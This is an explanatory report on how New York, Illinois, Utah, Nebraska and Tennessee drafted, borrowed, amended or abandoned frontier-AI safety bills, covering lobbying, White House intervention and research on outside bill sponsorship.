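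Gounardes told City & State that the result was "the strongest law in the country". New York's law is stronger than California's on reporting deadlines, repeat fines and rulemaking power, but unlike California's it has no whistleblower protections of its own. Phillips-Robins and Singer, who emphasise how closely the two laws match, found that New York had copied most of SB 53's legislative findings and many of its key definitions. Singer had helped lead the writing of the expert report behind SB 53. The bill's sponsors kept the reporting deadline and little else of substance from the version the New York Legislature passed, and they gained an office they had not originally asked for.

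The Assembly version of the amendment appeared on January 6, 2026, and Gounardes introduced the Senate version two days later. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, the Senate passed it 58–1 on January 28, the Assembly passed it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27. The original bill was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after Hochul signed the bill, so on paper New York's ban on deploying dangerous models was in force for eight days.

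### The campaign against the bill and its author

Industry groups had been lobbying Hochul since the summer. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, two technology trade associations, urged her to veto the bill. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in 2025. Transformer found that by October the network had also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google advertisements about the RAISE Act appeared more than six million times. One of its lobbying contracts covered "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting people to speak up and running online petitions.

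Both sides raised money for Governor Hochul. Dayen, executive editor of The American Prospect, reported that Tech:NYC and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, an opponent of the bill, had held fundraisers for her shortly before the redline. Bores also held one, which raised $250,000. Dayen's sources suggested that Hochul had delayed acting on the bill so she could raise money from both sides. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said that donations "have no impact on government decisions".

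The largest opponent was Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates). Its funders include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. After Bores joined the 2026 race for Congress in Manhattan's 12th district, the group named him as its first target. In the same week as Hochul's redline, an affiliate released the first advertisement against him, saying the RAISE Act would "crush innovation" and cost New York jobs.

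One person who had reviewed the redline told Lapowsky that their "gut reaction" was that the super PAC had scared Hochul. The timing fits that account, since the advertisement ran more than six months before the primary and days before the governor's decision. But it came at most a few days before the redline, if it came first at all, and a complete rewrite probably took longer than that to prepare. The group's earlier threats could have influenced her, as could the lobbying, the wish to match California or her own doubts about the text, and nobody has produced evidence showing which of these did.

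The spending continued after she signed. By February 2026 Leading the Future had raised more than $125 million for its work across the country and had recently spent $1 million on a single advertisement against Bores, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). The advertisement concerned his past work at Palantir, which Bores has said he left over its contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement. On primary day, June 23, Janssen (2026) made the industry's spending the subject of *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount to Tank This NY Democrat*.

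Bores lost the primary to Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the Assembly, according to CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026). Lasher is listed first among the 40 Assembly members who joined Bores on the RAISE Act, so the voters did not replace a supporter of AI regulation with an opponent. The crowded field also makes it hard to tell how much the advertisements hurt Bores. They did show other legislators that writing a frontier AI bill could bring a seven-figure campaign against them.

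Bores has kept working with bill authors in other states. In 2026 he, Wiener and Daniel Didech, an Illinois state representative, jointly called on AI companies to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up, according to a California State Senate press release.

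## Illinois's SB 315 and the reuse of other states' text

In May 2026 Mary Edly-Allen, a Democratic state senator from Grayslake, filed the text of SB 315, a frontier AI bill, and the Illinois Senate passed it ten days later. Most of its wording came from California's SB 53 and the final version of New York's RAISE Act. Its audit clause came from an earlier version of the RAISE Act, before New York legislators removed the audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, making Illinois the first state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

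### The bills that came first

Illinois legislators had been trying out bill text for more than a year. In February 2025 Daniel Didech, a Democratic representative from Buffalo Grove, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025). Under the bill, developers that had trained a model using at least $100 million of computing power would have to publish a safety protocol, report on risks every 90 days and hire an auditor each year. Parts of it resemble SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom had vetoed. It defined an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system", the phrase that a California committee had put into SB 1047 ten months earlier. It also listed the quality of a developer's protocol as a factor in whether the developer took reasonable care.

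A year later Edly-Allen introduced two quite different bills. SB 3312, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), did not require audits and copied SB 53 so closely that it included California's public computing cluster, renamed ILCompute. Whoever adapted the text missed at least one mention of California, in a clause on federal reporting rules that still referred to reporting incidents "to the State of California".

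The other, SB 3261, was the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It required yearly audits, banned the use or release of models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, and added duties for chatbots that children are likely to use. Didech introduced a House bill with the same title. Another House bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4799* (2026), took even its title from SB 53 and never left the Rules Committee.

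Senator Bill Cunningham's SB 3444 would have given developers much more. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A developer could also meet the publication conditions by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by signing a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. Developers stood to benefit from the bill, but its official summary does not say who proposed it.

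Edly-Allen passed none of these bills. SB 315 had started in January 2025 as a change to the state's Predatory Loan Prevention Act, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation. On May 11, 2026, Edly-Allen filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the whole text with a frontier AI bill, a move people in Sacramento would call a hijack. By then nine other senators had signed on to SB 3312, but the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) shows that it was still in committee, while Edly-Allen could change SB 315 by floor amendment. SB 3312 and SB 3444 went back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, the day after the Senate passed SB 315.

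### Who changed the text in May

At the first hearing, on May 13, the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, objected that nothing in the bill would stop a next-door neighbour from serving as the auditor. Six days later, Edly-Allen filed a second amendment that rewrote the audit clause. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that that week's amendments followed recommendations and requests from the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans.

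That list is fuller than any given for the last changes to SB 53, although it doesn't match names to clauses. Curran's complaint probably explains the new rules on who can be an auditor. Secure AI (the Secure AI Project) was an outside sponsor of SB 53, and Anthropic had given technical assistance on that bill, so both already knew much of the text.

The second amendment said that a developer was not responsible under the bill for a version of its model that an unaffiliated person had modified. Trade groups had asked California for a similar statement in September 2025 but did not get it. Two days after the statement was added in Illinois, the fourth amendment, another Illinois General Assembly *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), deleted it. That amendment made no other changes and included no explanation.

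OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill, and OpenAI said it wanted a national standard for the most capable models. The main opponent in the Senate was Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, the group backed by Andreessen Horowitz that had lobbied against the RAISE Act. Kudon told senators that audits would be expensive for startups with few lawyers or none. But only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to hire auditors, and most startups that size have lawyers. His better argument was that AI companies are growing so fast that $500 million will soon not be much.

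The Senate passed the bill 52–5 on May 21, and Didech carried it in the House, according to The Center Square's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026). *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Bos, 2026) set out the objections of NetChoice, a technology trade association, for the House hearing on May 26. Some of the objections were to a ban on deploying models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and to a vague definition of child safety risk. Both provisions were in a different bill, SB 3261, but not in the text the Senate had passed, so NetChoice had probably reused testimony written for SB 3261.

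### The three laws compared

The table compares SB 53 and the final RAISE Act with the Senate-passed version of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Subject | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Developers with the full duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
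| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how it "handles" each subject | How it "approaches" each subject |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
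| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower clause | Safety staff who report dangers or violations; older law covers other employees who report violations | None | Same as California |
| Statement of ownership | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

SB 315 copies California's core definitions nearly word for word. As in California and New York, a developer therefore has to report a theft of model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. The bill takes the 72-hour deadline, the higher fine for repeat violations, and the ownership statement with its fee from New York. Edly-Allen left out some of what Bores and Gounardes had won from Hochul. SB 315 uses California's looser word "approaches", and unlike the New York State Senate's text, it does not let a state office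 add disclosure duties by regulation.

SB 315 defines "artificial intelligence" as Illinois's Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act already does. Drafting offices make this sort of change to fit borrowed text into a state's own laws.

A few provisions go beyond both models. Large developers must publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. Illinois also lets developers follow an equivalent federal rule in place of the whole act, but only if that rule also requires independent audits. New York allows this substitution only for incident reports.

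### Where the audit clause came from

The Assembly's consultants had amended SB 1047 to make audits compulsory from 2028. A later version of the bill moved the start date up to 2026 and required developers to "annually retain a third-party auditor to perform an independent audit of compliance".

Bores and Gounardes put almost the same words in the RAISE Act. The clause was still in S 6953-A, an amended print from 2025 on the New York State Senate's website, but was gone by the time both houses passed the bill that June. Eleven months later it reappeared in Edly-Allen's first amendment, with little changed except the names of the agencies. Both versions require the developer to keep the auditor's report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, and require the lead auditor to sign it.

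Illinois legislators had already introduced their own audit clause, in Didech's 2025 bill and again in SB 3261. Under that clause, the audit would check whether the developer had written its safety plan clearly enough for anyone to tell if it had complied. SB 315 omits this check, which was useful because a vague plan is easy to comply with.

Edly-Allen's second amendment, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of May 19, then changed New York's clause considerably.

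| Subject | May 11 | May 19, and as the Senate passed it |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2027 | 2028 |
| Who can audit | Any third party | A competent third party with access to experts in frontier model safety, and no financial interest in the developer or the reverse |
| Payment | No rule | Cannot depend on the result |
| Access | Unredacted materials "as necessary" | Materials "reasonably necessary", but the developer can require on-site review and restrict notes and copies |
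| Main finding | Any instance of noncompliance | Whether the developer "substantially complied", and any material deviations |
| Copy for state officials on request | Redacted only where federal law requires | The developer can also redact trade secrets, among other things |
| Publication | No deadline | Within 30 days |

These changes make the auditor more independent and the report less revealing. Officials who ask for the report may get the same redacted copy as the public. But the bill exempts unredacted copies in the state's possession from public records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to see some.

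The audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company becomes a large frontier developer, if that is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it, released the required reports on new models, and avoided misleading statements about them. The auditor does not have to test any model. A developer with a weak framework could pass, as it could have under the audits that California's Assembly removed from SB 53. A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time.

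The clause requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Bos's strongest objection, made in May 2026, was that no such standards existed for frontier model safety and no body certified auditors to apply them. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to develop the expertise. That may be enough time to train people, but SB 315 does not assign anyone to write the standards.

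On May 15, four days after Edly-Allen's first amendment, Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which would add yearly outside verification to the RAISE Act. The state's new AI office would accredit the verifiers, and from 2029 developers could hire only accredited ones. Verifiers would also have to identify where a framework needs more clarity, which is close to the question in Didech's clause. Gounardes was therefore proposing something more like Illinois's wording at the same time as Illinois was adopting New York's old audit wording.

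### How the text moves between states

The legislators behind these bills know one another, as Bores's group text and his joint appeal with Wiener and Didech show. But Edly-Allen's office didn't need a private contact to find the audit clause, since the old print of New York's bill was public. The clause could also have come through Secure AI, which worked on the bills in both California and Illinois.

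Legislators in other states also borrowed, but from earlier bills. Michigan's House Bill 4668, which Representative Sarah Lightner introduced in June 2025, would require a published safety protocol and a yearly audit, as Didech's first bill did. In Massachusetts, Senator Barry Finegold's S.37 drew on the vetoed SB 1047. Neither had become law when Pritzker signed SB 315. Edly-Allen, by contrast, copied text that two governors had already signed.

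### What borrowing saves

Reusing another state's text saves drafting time. SB 3312 appeared four months after Newsom signed California's SB 53. Illinois has far fewer legislative staff per seat than California, and an aide who starts from an enacted law already has definitions of a frontier model and a catastrophic risk. The drafting office can then spend its time on agency names and cross-references.

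Reusing text saves even more work in negotiation. Wiener needed two bills and a panel of experts to reach terms that Newsom would sign, and Bores and Gounardes spent more than a year on theirs. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but it testified for SB 315, since it was already subject to most of the bill's requirements. Nearly all the argument in Springfield was about audits, the one major duty that neither earlier law contained. A bill's author can usually copy a settled clause without reopening the debate over it, but has to defend any improvements.

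Companies also gain something close to a single standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a national compliance standard in practice. Dougherty (2026) reports legislators' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market. Hochul had used SB 53's text in New York partly to achieve this uniformity.

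Levi and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, instead describe SB 315 as adding to an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are partly true. A developer can use the same definitions and much the same framework in all three states, but after a serious incident it has to notify four offices on two different deadlines. Kudon used the case for uniformity to argue against the audits, complaining that Illinois had broken a plan for three states to follow the same framework in the first year.

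### What comes with the borrowed text

Copying a bill's text also copies the compromises made in negotiating it. SB 3261 would have protected any employee who reported a danger, but SB 315 uses SB 53's term "covered employee", which includes only staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. That term was added to SB 53 in the bill's last weeks, and Wiener's office would not say who had been involved. Illinois legislators therefore adopted a limit whose origin they could not check from public sources. As in California, other employees who report a violation of the act must rely on the state's older whistleblower law.

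SB 3261's findings contain a smaller example. California's drafters had taken a sentence from the expert report but left out its mention of third-party evaluations. The findings repeat California's version, even though SB 3261 required third-party audits.

Copying can also carry over drafting mistakes. New York's law penalises anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing an ownership statement. It defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", but not "large frontier model". SB 315 repeats both the penalty and the undefined term. Another clause in the version the Senate passed exempts from public records requests any employee report "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. The number may have come from SB 3261, where those rules were in Section 30. A court could probably work out what the drafters meant in both cases, but an office that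 copies a clause can easily skip thinking about each term, which it would have to do if it wrote the clause from scratch.

The more lasting problem may be that shared text becomes hard to change. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Capitol News Illinois that "relatively modest baseline accountability standards" could get locked in as the long-term norm. The definition of a critical safety incident is a likely example. If a fourth state wanted companies to report stolen model weights before anyone was hurt, its legislators would have to change wording that three states now share, and companies could object that the state was breaking the standard, as Kudon did about the audits.

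## Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee: safety bills in legislatures with smaller staffs

In January 2026, Republican legislators in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee introduced frontier AI bills that combined text from California's SB 53 with rules on chatbots and children. Two of SB 53's outside sponsors, the Secure AI Project and Encode AI, supported all three bills. The White House intervened against the bills, and all three had failed by the end of April.

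### Aides, interns and short sessions

The bills' sponsors had much less help than Wiener did, because all three legislatures have far fewer staff per seat than California's. A Nebraska senator typically has two aides, one for legislation and one for administration. Most rank-and-file legislators in Utah have no year-round aide and rely on a student intern during the session. Central offices do most of the legal drafting: the Office of Legislative Research and General Counsel in Utah, the Office of Legal Services in Tennessee and the Revisor of Statutes in Nebraska.

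The three legislatures also had less time. Utah's constitution limits the yearly session to 45 days. Tennessee's limits legislators' expense payments to 90 days of session over two years. Nebraska's 2026 session had 60 working days, according to the Nebraska Bankers Association's *Floor Debate Continues as Hearings Wind Down* (2026), and ran from January 7 to April 17.

The hearing on Nebraska's LB1083 suggests how closely legislators could examine the bill's text. According to the transcript, Nebraska Legislature's *Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee February 9, 2026* (2026), the committee took up LB1083 between a chatbot bill and a proposed tax on money sent abroad. Senator Dungan was the only member who asked about particular sections. He asked whether the Legislature could lawfully let the Attorney General rewrite the bill's definitions, and what a new fund in the bill was for.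 The bill's author, Tanya Storer, answered that the power covered only a few terms. Storer offered to get back to him about the fund, then suggested it was for young people's mental health care, which was the fund's stated purpose.

California's committee analyses of Wiener's bills ran to dozens of pages and suggested changes. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement* (2026) on LB1083 is five pages long and only summarises the bill. It also misstates the minimum size of a covered chatbot as 10 million monthly users, when the bill set it at one million.

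### How similar the bills were

The table compares California's law with the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), or HB 286, and the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026). The Utah text is a version from January 28, and the Nebraska text is the bill as Storer introduced it.

| Subject | California SB 53 | Utah HB 286 | Nebraska LB1083 |
|---|---|---|---|
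| Child protection plan | None | Large frontier developers that run a widely used chatbot | Providers of widely used chatbots with revenue of at least $25 million |
| Theft of model weights | Developer reports it only if it causes death or injury | Developer always reports it | Developer always reports it |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | Attorney General |
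| Who can report a danger that breaks no law | Safety staff | Any employee | Any employee |
| Who can change the definitions | Legislature | Legislature | Attorney General, by regulation |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, or $50,000 for chatbot providers |

All three bills would have made developers explain how outsiders help them assess both the danger of a catastrophe and "the effectiveness of mitigations of catastrophic risks". The phrase appears in Tennessee's bill, according to the bill-tracking site LegiList. Any aide could have copied it from SB 53, which is a simple explanation for some of the overlap.

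The rules on children are better evidence of a shared draft because they can't have come from SB 53, which has none. Utah and Nebraska both covered chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and were "foreseeably likely to be accessed by minors". Both defined the danger as behaviour toward a minor that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress if a human did it. Tennessee's bill had the same title as Illinois's SB 3261, the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* also groups the four states' bills together.

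One section of the Utah bill is called "Transfer of frontier developer obligations", but nothing in it concerns transfers. Nebraska's bill has a transfer clause, which makes the buyer responsible when a developer sells all its rights to a model. Utah's drafters probably removed a similar clause and forgot to change the heading.

The Utah and Nebraska bills, at least, therefore very likely came from a common draft. The wording alone can't show who wrote it. Nebraska's bill was public from January 15, so someone in Utah could have worked from that, although there was little time. A shared draft also doesn't show whether an advocacy group took it to the legislators or the legislators asked for it.

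Someone in each state also adapted the text. Utah's version split the safety plan into two documents, one on catastrophic risks and one on children, and sent incident reports to the state's existing AI office. It also set up an account that could pay for technical advisers to the Attorney General. The bill would have cost the state about $208,000 a year, according to the Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note H.B. 286* (2026).

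In some respects these Republican bills were stricter than California's law. They required reports of stolen model weights even if nobody had been hurt, and they protected employees who had no safety role. SB 53 had contained both rules until amendments in its last weeks removed them. Nebraska's bill also gave its Attorney General the power over definitions that the California Attorney General lost in those amendments. The common draft may therefore have been close to what SB 53's sponsors wanted before they had to bargain with companies and Newsom's staff.

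### What the authors and advocates said about the drafting

The clearest account comes from Nebraska, where Andrew Doris, a senior policy analyst at the Secure AI Project, told the committee that he had worked with Storer and Senator Bosn, who introduced the bill together, "to develop LB1083". He described his employer as a small nonprofit that helps lawmakers craft policy. He said that governments are not always the best place to write highly technical requirements. The committee's chair, Mike Jacobson, replied that he tended to agree that they "really need experts to advise them".

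Storer's opening speech did not mention the Secure AI Project. Senator Riepe later asked whether Storer's staff had come across Utah's and Wyoming's laws, and Storer was not familiar with either. Fiefia's very similar bill was before the Utah House at the time. The question followed a witness's remarks about decentralised computing, so Storer may have thought it was about that. Still, the answer suggests that the two bills were connected through advocates rather than legislators. Riepe said he was "a big fan of copy-catting when we should", and Storer agreed that there was no need to reinvent the wheel.

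Businesses also helped with the text. Storer offered an amendment to exclude customer-service chatbots and internal business tools, and told the committee that the banking industry had led the request for it. Google supported Eliot Bostar's LB1185, the chatbot bill that the committee heard first that day. Another senator asked Bostar whether TechNet, the technology trade group, had brought him the bill. He said it began with his own interest in the subject and that he had then worked with the industry on the wording.

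According to PYMNTS (2026), the Utah bill's author was Doug Fiefia, a former Google executive. A press release that Utah Policy published, *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, describes the bill as "crafted with extensive input from AI experts and child safety groups", but it names only two organisations, the Secure AI Project and Encode AI, and quotes an employee of each. Fiefia's time at Google probably made it easier for him to judge what they proposed, but it doesn't show that he wrote the text. The release doesn't say that he did, whereas Bores says he wrote his own first draft.

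The evidence from Tennessee is indirect. The bill's authors were Senator Ken Yager and Representative Zachary, but Doris presented it to the state's AI Advisory Council on April 14 and answered the argument that it conflicted with federal policy. An organisation that presents and defends a bill has usually helped write it, though this one could have joined afterwards.

### The lobbying and the charge of left-wing influence

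Most of what is known about the two groups' spending comes from the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026), an article based on public records. In Nebraska, both groups hired lobbyists from the same firm, Radcliffe, Gilbertson & Brady, within days of each other in early January, before Storer introduced the bill on January 15. By mid-March the groups had spent a combined total of nearly $50,000 on lobbying in the state. In Tennessee they also registered lobbyists before the bill appeared, and again seem to have shared a firm.

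In Utah, the two groups registered lobbyists in the months before Fiefia introduced his bill. Encode also gave his campaign $10,000 in January, days before he introduced it. These details come from the newspaper's reading of the records, but neither group disputed them in the replies the newspaper printed.

The timing is weak evidence of who had the idea, though the newspaper treats it as suspicious. A group that expects to lobby in a session has to hire someone around the time the session opens, whether it proposed the bill or a legislator asked for its help. Fiefia's bill also probably took longer to prepare than the few days between the donation and the bill's introduction. The donation does show that Encode was a political supporter of Fiefia as well as a source of advice.

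The groups also tried to show that voters supported them. Encode commissioned a poll in Utah and cited it in mass text messages urging voters to contact their representatives. According to the press release on Fiefia's bill, 90 percent of Utah voters supported requiring AI developers to have safety protocols to manage critical risks and protect children. In Nebraska, Storer cited a poll of 500 registered voters in which 85 percent supported a similar requirement. In Tennessee, the two groups ran a campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety, which promoted another commissioned poll. These results show that the general idea was popular, but they are weaker evidence of support for the bills themselves, because few people will oppose a measure described to them as protecting children.

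Critics on the right argue that the groups were steering Republicans toward a left-wing agenda. The Washington Examiner points out that Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, interned for Cori Bush, then a Democratic member of Congress. In 2023 Revanur said Encode's main funders were the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, a liberal billionaire. The Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors. Its head, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which is funded by Dustin Moskovitz, a major Democratic donor. *The AI Safety Racket*, an article in the newsletter The Dossier, describes the child-safety rules as cover for a "Moskovitz-funded regulatory agenda".

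Adam Billen of Encode replied that the group is nonpartisan and works with both parties. A spokesman for the Secure AI Project said that the public in every state where it works overwhelmingly supports guardrails on AI, which probably explains "much of the inbound interest we have from elected officials". He did not say which legislators had approached the group, so his reply doesn't show how any of these three bills began.

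The financial links show who paid the advocates, but not why legislators agreed with them. LB1083 had its own conservative support in Nebraska, where the Nebraska Family Alliance, the Nebraska Catholic Conference and the Attorney General's office all testified for it. The Catholic Conference's witness said the group was there mainly for the child-protection part, so The Dossier is probably right that this part won over people who would not have supported rules on catastrophic risk alone. But nobody hid the catastrophic-risk part, since Doris spoke to the committee about cyberattacks and bioweapons, and the bill's opening findings mention "grave and catastrophic risks" before children.

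In March 2026, the Washington Examiner published an opinion piece, *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation*, that defended Fiefia's bill as measured. Conservatives were divided over these bills, and the most powerful opponent was a Republican administration.

### The executive order and the White House memo

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration also threatened to withhold federal money, such as broadband grants, from states whose rules it considered too restrictive, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*.

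The order made an exception for child safety, which supporters of the three bills relied on. Storer told the committee that LB1083 fell within the exception and that the order was aimed only at "unconstitutional or onerous" state laws. NetChoice, the technology trade association, opposed Tennessee's bill, arguing that the exception was narrow and did not cover the safety plans, the disclosures about catastrophic risk or the fines for frontier developers. NetChoice read the bills more accurately, since most of their rules for frontier developers had nothing to do with children.

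The White House acted first in Utah, where a House committee had unanimously approved Fiefia's bill. On February 12, its Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), saying that the office was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the memo went to Kirk Cullimore, the majority leader of the state Senate, which had not yet received the bill.

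The memo cited no specific clause and contained no requested changes, so Fiefia had nothing to negotiate over. White House officials had also talked to him several times and told him no amendment would help, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a commentary that favoured the bill. Supporters responded with digital billboards in Salt Lake City aimed at David Sacks, the president's AI adviser. Governor Spencer Cox had said regulation should be left to the states, but the House put the bill on hold, and it failed. A separate bill on companion chatbots kept advancing after the memo, News From The States reported. The committee vote on Fiefia's bill had been unanimous, so its sudden stop is hard to explain except by the White House's opposition.

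### Tennessee's amended bill

In Tennessee, Yager promoted the whole bill to the Senate Judiciary Committee on March 24. On April 7 he told the Commerce and Labor Committee that the White House had called that morning and that he was offering an amendment at its suggestion. Axios quoted him as saying that the amended bill "does not regulate an entity simply because they are a frontier developer" but "only chatbots."

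Accounts of the amended text conflict. MultiState also reports that the amendment removed the rules for frontier models, but StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) describes a bill that still required safety plans for catastrophic risks. StateScoop lists the $500 million revenue threshold and the minimum of a million monthly users among the changes that narrowed the bill. Those thresholds were probably in the original bill, since the Memphis Flyer's summary of it includes both and Nebraska's bill had both in January. Yager's own statement is better evidence of what the White House wanted removed.

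Although the bill had been amended to suit the White House, the Senate sent it back to the Commerce and Labor Committee on April 15. The House passed its version the next day by 94 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026), but the Senate never voted on it. Nobody has explained publicly why the bill failed in the Senate. A person involved in the legislation told Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, that the intervention had "sabotaged a lot of negotiation" over a national framework, because the framework needed the support of Tennessee's Senator Marsha Blackburn, among others.

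Mitchell also gives a rare example of what the White House says in such calls. Joe Nicola, a Republican state senator in Missouri, had a bill that would make the owners and operators of AI systems responsible for harm the systems cause. Alex Meyer, the White House's director of intergovernmental affairs, told him that the bill was too broad and that some penalties were "a bit steep". After the call, Nicola began an 11th version of the bill to address these concerns.

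### Nebraska's replaced bill

According to Axios, White House officials also spoke to legislators in Nebraska, and the outcome was an amendment that focused the bill narrowly on chatbots. The committee's statement shows that it went further, voting 7 to 0 to replace the entire text of LB1083 with that of LB939, a bill by another senator, Dave Murman. This removed the text that the Secure AI Project had helped develop, though Storer's name stayed on the bill.

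Murman's text would have barred minors from using chatbots with human-like features and required companies to put users' wellbeing ahead of profit. Users could also have sued for up to $10,000 per incident, or for their actual losses if those were higher. An administration that wanted less regulation is unlikely to have chosen these terms, so the replacement probably came from the senators, though the White House may have wanted the frontier rules removed. Industry opposition may also explain the removal. Nobody had testified against LB1083 in February, but on March 18, six days before the committee's amendment appeared, the technology trade association CCIA sent Storer a letter opposing the bill (CCIA, 2026).

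The full Legislature never voted on the amended bill, which died on April 17, the last day of the session. Bostar's LB1185, the chatbot bill that Google had supported, became law the same day as part of a bill on agricultural data. Storer and eight other senators then proposed a study of state and federal AI legislation to help write a future Nebraska bill. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Resolution 421* (2026) would assign the study to the Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee, which had removed the frontier rules from LB1083.

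## What studies show about outside drafting and staff capacity

Advocacy groups supplied text or advice for frontier AI bills in California, which has one of the country's largest legislative staffs, and in Nebraska, where a senator typically has two aides. Research on ordinary bills suggests that such outside help is common. Kroeger (2022), in *Groups as Lawmakers*, used staff analyses of California bills from 1993 to 2014 to identify outside sponsors. Forty percent of the bills introduced had one, as did more than 60 percent of those that became law.

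### How many California bills have an outside sponsor

Journalists have made the same kind of count. California Healthline's *Lobbyists Sponsor Almost 40% of Bills in Calif. Legislature* reports the San Jose Mercury News' result, and Lake Tahoe News' *Interest groups often write legislation* reports the Sacramento Bee's. The public broadcaster KQED published its own count in 2015 in *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself*.

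| Who counted | Bills covered | Share with a listed sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Kroeger | 1993–2014 | 40 percent |
| Mercury News | 2007–08 | 39 percent |
| Sacramento Bee | 2011–12 | 27 percent |
| KQED | 2013–14 | 15 percent |
| KQED | 2015, up to mid-April | 5 percent |

Legislators probably stopped naming the lobbyists, who are unlikely to have lost most of this business in eight years. One Democratic legislator's chief of staff told KQED that the Capitol had learned from the Mercury News' 2010 coverage to stop identifying so many bills as having sponsors.

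KQED's method also found fewer sponsors. According to its methods note, reporters searched 20,214 bill analyses for variations of the phrase "sponsored by", which would miss an analysis that only put the word "sponsor" beside a group's name. Most of the 22 years Kroeger studied also came before the 2010 coverage. But one of Kroeger's robustness tests implies that sponsors still appeared on roughly a third or more of Assembly bills in 2009–14. The search method therefore probably explains much of the gap, and KQED's 15 percent is best read as a minimum.

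### Why sponsored bills pass more often

Kroeger's two percentages imply that a bill with an outside sponsor was more than twice as likely to become law as a bill without one. In 2013–14, 67 percent of the bills on KQED's shorter list became law, compared with 43 percent of all bills.

Some of this gap could come from differences between the bills themselves, since a member of the minority party, for example, has less chance of passing anything. To account for this, Kroeger paired each sponsored bill with an unsponsored one that was similar in features such as the author's party status, the bill's length, its number of cosponsors and whether it was an urgency bill. Sponsored bills still passed more often, by about 39 percentage points. The advantage was about 40 points when the only sponsors were state agencies or local governments, and about 21 points when at least one was a private group.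 The smaller figure is the relevant one for SB 1047 and SB 53, because their outside sponsors were all advocacy groups.

Even the 21 points may not be the effect of sponsorship. Matching removes only measured differences between bills, and the important ones here are hard to measure. An experienced lobbyist offers an idea when it has a fair chance and takes it to a legislator who can get it passed. A group can also join a bill that a legislator has already committed to, as SB 1047's sponsors did after Wiener had published his outline. The unsponsored bills also include some that nobody tries very hard to pass.

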